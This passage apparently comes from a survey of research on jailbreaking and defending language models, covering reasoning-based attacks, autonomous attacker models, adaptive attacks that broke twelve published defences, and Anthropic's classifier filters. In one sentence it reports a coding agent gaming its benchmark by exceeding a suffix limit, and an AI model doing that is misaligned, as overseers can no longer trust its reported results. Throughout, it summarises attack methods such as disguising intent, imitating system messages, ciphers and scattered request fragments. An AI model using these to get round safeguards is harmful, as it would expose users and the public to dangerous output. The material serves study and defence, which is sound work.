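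The target model's reasoning made little difference when another model attacked it by rewriting harmful requests. The attacker had up to 25 attempts per request and learned from each failure. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. It often began by removing any sign of bad intent, for example by turning the request into a general educational question.

Zaremba and colleagues blamed this result on the scoring. The StrongREJECT grader compared each reply with the original harmful request, but OpenAI's policy might allow the same reply to the rewritten one. This explanation fits the paper's examples, such as a general account of how people used to get away with plagiarism. It also means the test couldn't show whether reasoning helps against an attacker who keeps rewriting realistic requests. The researchers compared the policy to a law and the model to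 a judge. More time to think can help a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't resolve ambiguities in the law.

They also found that an attacker could use a prompt to make the model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A company could watch for unusually short reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length, and in those longest cases the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

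In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning could also make smaller open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 more robust. But if an attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. In Struppek and colleagues' prefilling study, some models set out harmful information in their reasoning before refusing, which suggests one way this could happen. Mia and colleagues found a similar problem in AI agents, whose planning could remain unsafe even when a defence blocked the harmful final answer.

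The benefit also depends on a model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, developers still have to train on a wide range of inputs, as with ordinary refusal training.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

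Even a model that reasons well may be unable to determine why somebody is asking a question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1. A user asked for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic material remotely. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like a technical calculation, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

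OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to produce what it calls safe completions. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as much as the policy allows. If the user openly states an intention to cause harm, the policy still calls for a refusal.

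This approach depends less on guessing the user's intentions, which an attacker can misrepresent. But it also withholds details that some honest professionals need.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. In a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests but left it about the same on malicious ones. The prompts came from ordinary use, so these results are weak evidence about how the method performs against a determined attacker.

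Safe completions also make older jailbreak scores harder to interpret. A judge that looks for stock refusals would count a harmless overview as a successful attack. The StrongREJECT formula is better because it measures usefulness, but it can still give a high score to a specific and convincing answer that the policy allows. A fall in the refusal rate may now mean a model has become easier to jailbreak, or only better at giving safe partial answers.

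A simple success rate also counts a minor slip the same as a detailed weapon recipe, so Yuan and colleagues graded how much harm each unsafe answer could cause, using 620 prompts related to biological risks. The risk of harm was moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

In February 2025, two months after OpenAI published deliberative alignment, *H-CoT*, by Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, described an attack on the reasoning that models use to decide whether a request is safe. They tested it on 50 requests for criminal plans presented as teaching material. OpenAI's o1 initially refused about 98% of these requests, but under the attack its refusal rate fell below 2% in some tests. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refused fewer than 10% even without the attack.

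The attack exploited the reasoning that these products showed to users, so Kuo and colleagues asked developers to consider the risks of displaying a model's safety reasoning. Hiding it would make this attack harder, but would also make it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reported another attack on reasoning, with success rates of 94% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. It found that long stretches of harmless reasoning weakened the refusal signal in a model's activations and drew attention away from the harmful words. Changing particular attention heads also affected refusal, which is evidence that these heads helped cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a similar shift of attention with an adversarial suffix.

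*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded more often than H-CoT on o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These results are consistent with the finding that reasoning helps a model recognise a harmful request written in cipher. Most of the attacks in Zaremba and colleagues' tests targeted the model's answer, whereas the newer ones target the reasoning that was supposed to protect it. OpenAI had a plausible account of why earlier models failed, and its defence worked against earlier jailbreaks, but attackers could then study that defence and design new jailbreaks against it.

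### Models that attack other models

Since 2023, PAIR and TAP had used language models to write jailbreaks, but within a search procedure that researchers had designed. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model could plan and carry out an attack through an ordinary conversation.

The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a harmful goal and one set of instructions, then talked to a target for ten turns without human help. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The attackers mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical scenarios, and gradually asked for more.

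The study, in *Nature Communications*, reports an overall success rate of 97%, meaning that 68 of the 70 harmful requests received the highest harm score at least once across all the pairings of attacker and target. Each request had 360 chances to receive that score, from four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, so the figure does not measure how likely one attacker is to jailbreak one model in one conversation.

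Results for individual targets are more informative, although they still combine all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm score to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%. The researchers gave this score only to detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, but could not confirm that all of them were accurate. When they put the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 reached the highest score on only about 4%.

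Success also depended on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its strategy or stopped acting as the attacker. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, elicited only four top-scoring replies out of 900. Reasoning seems to have helped the attackers, but it was not enough by itself, since Qwen3 also reasoned and usually failed.

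The attackers also depended on human expertise. They did not appear able to succeed when the researchers simply told them to jailbreak the target, and most of their techniques came from the fuller instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing. But people only have to write such instructions once, and anyone who obtains them can reuse them.

This weakens the case for defences that only a skilled person can break. If 1,000 people want a harmful answer and 1% have the necessary skill, ten people can break such a defence. If the others can run an attacking model, all 1,000 may be able to break it, and each can run many conversations at once. A defence is still useful if it makes each attempt less likely to work, but its designers can no longer rely on most attackers lacking skill or patience.

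Developers could train models to refuse to attack other models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped attacking on ethical grounds after recognising that a jailbreak had succeeded. But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are open models, so a determined user could undo that training.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried adding a safety reminder to every message the target received, much as Xie and colleagues had done with ChatGPT in 2023. In a test with ten requests and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages led to an answer with the highest harm score. They did not measure how much the reminder interfered with ordinary use.

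Claude 4 Sonnet's low rate shows that some models could resist these particular attackers. But the attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* succeeded 94% of the time against the same model. It also succeeded 94% of the time against o4-mini, compared with 34% for the autonomous attackers. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gaps are approximate, but a model that resisted one automated attacker could still be vulnerable to another. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated conversational attack that succeeded on at least 61% of requests with each of eleven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

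## October 2025: twelve published defences are tested again

By 2020, researchers had carried out several mass re-tests of defences for image classifiers. A comparable test for language models came in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% against most. The fourteen researchers included staff from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on the image re-tests. The study appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

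Only two of the twelve defences, circuit breakers and RPO, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. A tester can treat the two problems alike, because in both an attacker looks for text that makes the model do what its developer tried to prevent. But some defences against prompt injection have no equivalent for jailbreaks, so not every lesson about them applies to jailbreaks.

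In a smaller study in March, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past eight prompt-injection defences, each more than half the time. One of these, a detector from the company Protect AI, flagged 61% of ordinary injections but at most 10% after the researchers tuned the planted text against it. They used two small open models and had white-box access, so the results might have been different with stronger models or less informed attackers.

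### One loop, four attackers

Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. Score: the attacker tries them on the defended system and rates how close each came to working.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. Update: the attacker uses the results to write better candidates, and starts again.

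GCG and PAIR both follow this pattern. A static test stops after the second step, and its candidates come from attacks on other systems.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker was GCG, which they tried only on RPO because they consider gradients unreliable for text. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It was given a description of the defence, proposed a text, received the reply and the score, and tried again. Training adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely, which made it better at breaking that particular defence.

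The search attacker kept a varied pool of candidate attacks and didn't change its model's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some of the candidates, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The graded rating matters because a pass-or-fail result would be the same for an attack that nearly worked and one that came nowhere close.

The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AI agent to come across while working, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revised the text.

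Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can exploit flaws in the scoring. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, so the higher score did not show whether the defence worked.

### The results

Eight of the ten prompt-injection defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as email while an attacker plants text to divert it. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Without any defence, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded on Gemini 30% of the time and the search attack 100%.

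| Type | Defence | Target | Static or original test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | – | 96–98% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 4–10%, average of original tests | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
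| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every trial |

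Several of these defences had done little even against the static attack. Spotlighting reduced its success rate on Gemini only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues also mention static rates as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but that figure is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign. The rate for MetaSecAlign alone was already 5%, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time against the combination.

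PIGuard held up best, at a price. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The static attack never succeeded on it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The Spotlighting result fits poorly with Nasr and colleagues' claim that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, although their search results varied a lot between runs. They believed a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini but did not test this.

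### Why each type failed

Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. The search attacker instead presented the planted task as a step the agent had to complete first, so reminding the model of the user's task did not protect it.

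Like GCG, RPO uses gradients to find text to add to the prompt, but the text is meant to make the model refuse a collection of known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat it on 98% of requests. In one published example, the attacker set the request in a spy thriller, a type of disguise that users had been sharing since 2022. RPO may not generalise well even to attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran five existing attacks on two older models and found that RPO lowered their success rates by an average of only 2.2%.

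StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of injections. The attacker got past StruQ mostly by imitating messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the training of image classifiers, which also failed when it used a fixed set of attacks. It made the classifiers more robust only when it included a search for new attacks against the current version of the model.

They give the same explanation for circuit breakers, but it fits less well. Circuit breakers scramble a model's activations during harmful answers, and they were trained on such answers rather than on attacks. The attacks' 100% success rate shows that prompts can get round the scrambling, as human testers had already shown in 2024. It doesn't show whether the prompts worked by leading the model to represent harmful answers differently or in some other way.

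The filters are separate classifiers, most of them small models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Many of the attacks that got past them looked like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires a certain record. Such a note is an attack only because of its context, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many genuine notes.

The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attacker found wording that still let the model repeat the key but changed its main task, so a system meant to judge a message's sentiment checked whether it was spam instead.

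MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions again, the planted text must have caused them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence. When given a full one, it wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

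The attacker gained by moving last against MELON, but the defence was already weak before the attacker learned anything about it. The search attacker used methods such as codes, other languages and fake system logs, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. The defences' developers could have tried those methods themselves or asked other people to attack the defences. They couldn't always have run the same search, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025, and the papers on Spotlighting, RPO and circuit breakers date from 2024.

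### People against programs

People and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each of them, at least one person succeeded, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries.

This compares a crowd with a single run of a search program, so the people had many more chances to succeed. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two, so it was roughly as good as a strong individual. But a public chatbot faces a crowd, and one person's successful prompt can spread to everyone else.

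The contest also gives some idea of how much a defence slowed people down. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Submissions sometimes succeeded more often with a defence, as with Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate rose from 29% to 44%. This doesn't mean Spotlighting helped attackers, because the rate rose when people who had found a working attack kept submitting new versions of it to earn more points for shorter texts.

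### Objections

Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors does not provide real security. But no real attacker has unlimited resources, and a company still needs to know how much effort an attack takes, because many people will not attempt one that takes a day. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring robustness by the computation an attacker needs, and finds that this could differ by a factor of about five between types of harm within one model.

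The objection is weaker for the search attack, though. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one. The reinforcement-learning attack took more work because it involved training a model. It had the highest success rates against both jailbreak defences, so the study doesn't show how easily someone could break those defences.

Another possible criticism is that the attacker had information a customer would not have. The search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which showed whether a small change had helped. But the people in the contest didn't know whether a defence was present and still beat every filter, although they could watch the agent's reasoning, which somebody who plants text on a web page usually can't.

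The researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, while companies combine several. They report that combining filters did not stop their attacks. Their tests with MetaSecAlign also in effect combined two defences, the model itself and a filter protecting it. The search attack succeeded 82% of the time when the filter was Model Armor and 64% when it was PIGuard.

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same prompts as the first. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that passes both is

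p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna and Llama 2. Where their data were precise enough to tell, the full stack let through more attacks than they would have expected from testing each safeguard separately. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model also tended to succeed on the same requests, so some of the overlap came from the requests themselves. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of attempts with a different attack that used a thirtieth of the search budget. Stacking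 can help, but its benefit has to be measured by testing the complete stack against more than one kind of attack.

Nasr and colleagues accept that their figures don't rank the defences, because they followed each paper's own benchmark where they could. RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71%, for example, measure different things. Even on AgentDojo, they used only 80 scenarios, so a rate of 71% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. These problems don't undermine the main finding, which depends on whether attacks succeeded and not on small differences between rates.

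A more important limit is that the researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its injections to each defence, restored attack success against most defences that had stopped the static version. It treats CaMeL as an exception, immune to reworded injections as long as its rules are correct. So the re-test doesn't show that every possible defence against prompt injection fails. This solution has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks, because the person who gives the instructions is the attacker and there is no trusted plan to protect.

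### Why language models are harder to test

The developers of these defences could have learned from earlier work on image classifiers, so their weak tests look careless. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial excuse in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Image-classifier defences were easier to test because researchers usually limited how much an attacker could change each pixel and counted any wrong label as a success. A program could search the permitted changes efficiently and reliably found worse cases than people did.

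None of this holds for jailbreaks. An attacker may write anything, so testers have no bounded set of inputs to search. People disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and gradients work poorly on text. Without a strong automatic attack, testing a defence well takes skill and time. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat a result.

Automatic judges can also make a defence look better than it is. If a defence blocks every answer that a judge labels harmful, and a researcher scores it with the same judge, the measured attack success rate will be zero even if the judge misses half of all harmful answers.

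Rando and colleagues also mention the opposing view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than image attacks in one respect, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier has to label every image correctly. They suggest that researchers should either demonstrate real-world weaknesses or work on small, precisely defined problems where they can measure progress.

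Their argument helps explain weak testing, but it doesn't justify strong claims based on it. If researchers lack a good attack, a low success rate is weaker evidence of safety, and their paper should claim less. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to make them easy for others to attack.

### Defence papers in 2026

Some researchers now test their defences more strictly. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a prompt-injection defence against an adapted version of Nasr and colleagues' attack, with 200 queries per scenario and then, for Gemini 2.5, 500. The extra queries made the attack more successful against older defences but not against AttriGuard. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that three versions of GCG designed to evade its detector succeeded at most 19% of the time.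 That test used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and only one family of attack.

In other papers, the attacks described as adaptive are adapted little to the defence. One test in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) added standard injection phrases to existing jailbreaks. Another replaced words with synonyms to evade part of the defence, but the overall detection rate rose. An attacker who could see that result would have dropped the synonyms.

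*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests its detector against three attacks, including a gradient attack on 20 prompts. The gradient attack needed to push the detector's score below zero, but over 100 steps it lowered the average only from 3.681 to 3.675. The detector may be robust, or the attack may not have been working, as happened with attacks on image defences that spoiled the gradient.

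Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. They reported that one combination of defences cut the success rates of those attacks by an average of 97.4% on the two older models. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences, and explain that testing every attack against every defence would have taken too many resources. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations still used a fixed attack strategy and that most left out the false positive rate. Practice has changed in some papers, but researchers still have no shared standard for how hard an adaptive attacker must try.

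AI agents may make strong tests easier to run. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published white-box attacks and had them write better ones. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Their best attack, developed on other models, succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The researchers argue that any new defence should survive this kind of attack before anyone believes claims that it is robust.

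That would set a minimum but would not replace human testers. The agents improved attacks that use gradients to force a chosen output, and success at this is easier to score than a persuasive conversation. They also needed supervision. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent began to game the test by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying one random starting point after another.

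## 2025 to 2026: filters around deployed models

Most jailbreak research tests a model on its own, but companies often put filters around the models they sell. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters against ten published attacks across seven models. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter, so success rates measured on an unfiltered model can overstate the danger of a filtered product.

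The table gives results for each filter. The last column covers TAP, the branching search from 2023, with GPT-4o as the target.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | TAP attempts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 35% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 63% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 21% |
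| o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 2% |

PromptGuard flagged every request in the test without jailbreaks, including the harmless ones, so its perfect score against TAP doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The result for o3 is better evidence. It blocked 14% of the harmless requests, but many of these, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately written to resemble harmful ones. Each check took about seven seconds and cost about one cent.

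Xin and colleagues, whose study appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026, did not adapt any of the attacks to evade the filters. The attacks had been designed to target models. In the October 2025 re-test, by contrast, attackers who tuned their text against PromptGuard got past it 94% of the time.

### A narrower aim

Refusal training is meant to make a model decline every kind of harmful request. Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), had the narrower aim of blocking universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

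The researchers reasoned that a person without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next would be of limited use to such a person. To illustrate this, they modelled a project as a series of steps, each with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can try again, so the calculation only illustrates why long projects are easier to disrupt.

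When Anthropic put these filters around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed what they were not meant to stop, including jailbreaks that are not universal, harms unrelated to these weapons, and single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Jailbreaking Claude into writing malware, for example, would not count as a failure of the filters.

Targeting the filters narrowly also limits the harm to honest users, because few conversations come near the forbidden subjects. The filters mainly affect people who work in those fields, and Anthropic lets some of them use its models without the filters after checking who they are.

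### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues called their filters Constitutional Classifiers because the training starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not. The developers then make the filters in four steps:

1. They write lists of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry, and the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
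2. A model without refusal training writes requests in all the categories, along with answers to them.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase this material and recast some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers fine-tune two language models on the results, together with ordinary harmless conversations. One becomes the input filter and the other the output filter.

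If a new danger appears, the developers can quickly change the rules and generate new examples. But the disguises in the training data still come from known jailbreaks.

The input filter reads the prompt. Its training also teaches it to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded reply might get past the output filter. The output filter reads only the reply and gives it a new score after every token, so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. In training, the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful is

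p(t) = (1 − w) × s(t) + w × max(s(1), …, s(t))

where s(t) is the score at token t. In use, only the maximum matters, because a single score above the threshold ends the reply. If the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply stops at the second token. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, since the filter then learns from only one token in each reply. The developers therefore start with w at 0 and gradually raise it to 1.

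### The bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, but the estimate is uncertain enough that Anthropic claims only "over 3,000". Each participant tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

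None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant got answers to more than six, even across all their submissions. One submission initially seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the reply.

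The best submissions mostly took advantage of the scoring. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so no company could have sold it. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand attacks by skilled people for thousands of hours, but it didn't show whether a usable filter could do the same.

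Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of harmless categories. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the prompts were written to evade filters, but the set of prompts was fixed in advance, and the bounty participants never attacked this version.

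### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, and at each one participants had to get a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

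Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days after nobody had in the first five. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Another nearly had one, but needed to feed the model parts of one answer and change the prompt for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later credited the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but the bug bounty, which had 183 active participants, had ended without one.

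The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals, all of which people had used against earlier defences, but they took much longer to work here. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. In the 2024 tests of circuit breakers and similar defences, professional testers needed an average of 13 to 17 minutes per successful attack, although each of those attacks only had to get an answer to one request.

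The demonstration helped attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal without expertise would struggle to judge, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. But the winners all succeeded near the end, so a longer contest might have produced more.

### Planning for jailbreaks that get through

In the safeguards report it published with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic allowed that jailbreaks might sometimes get past the filters. It assumed that a would-be weapon maker needs help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days is much less useful. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

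To find jailbreaks, the company kept a bounty open with rewards of up to $26,000 and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets. It also ran slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. Once it knew about a jailbreak, it could have a model write many variations and retrain the filters on them.

Anthropic tested this process on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, sorted by date. Training the filter on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also increased the share of advanced biology questions that the filter wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

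This approach partly offsets the attacker's advantage of moving last, because the defender can respond. It works only if the defender notices the jailbreak, and it does little against an attacker who needs just a short exchange. Anthropic acknowledged that it had less protection against this threat. It also warned that the filters it was deploying were smaller than those in the demonstration and might be weaker.

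### Reading both sides of a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's separate input and output filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, apparently harmless text, such as a computer program, and the model puts them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model replies in metaphors or substitute names, which an output filter can't decode without the prompt.

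The researchers replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together as the reply is generated. If the user has defined "food flavorings" as a code, the classifier can take that into account when it checks a reply that uses the phrase. The disadvantage was that it needed 50% more computing than the separate filters, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

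To reduce the cost, the researchers had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one could raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm led to another check instead of a refusal. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs a third of a unit and passes on 10% of traffic, the average cost is

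1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the two stages cost less than half as much as running the large classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier. The probe reads activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter needs about 8 billion. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens to make it less likely that one odd token would trigger it.

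When the probe flags an exchange, the system calls a larger classifier and combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Two classifiers agreed more often, so combining them helped less.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

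| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the filters need less computing. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the practical version of January 2025. The final system refused 0.05% of a month's traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% of January 2025, but the drop from the separate filters in the table is about a third.

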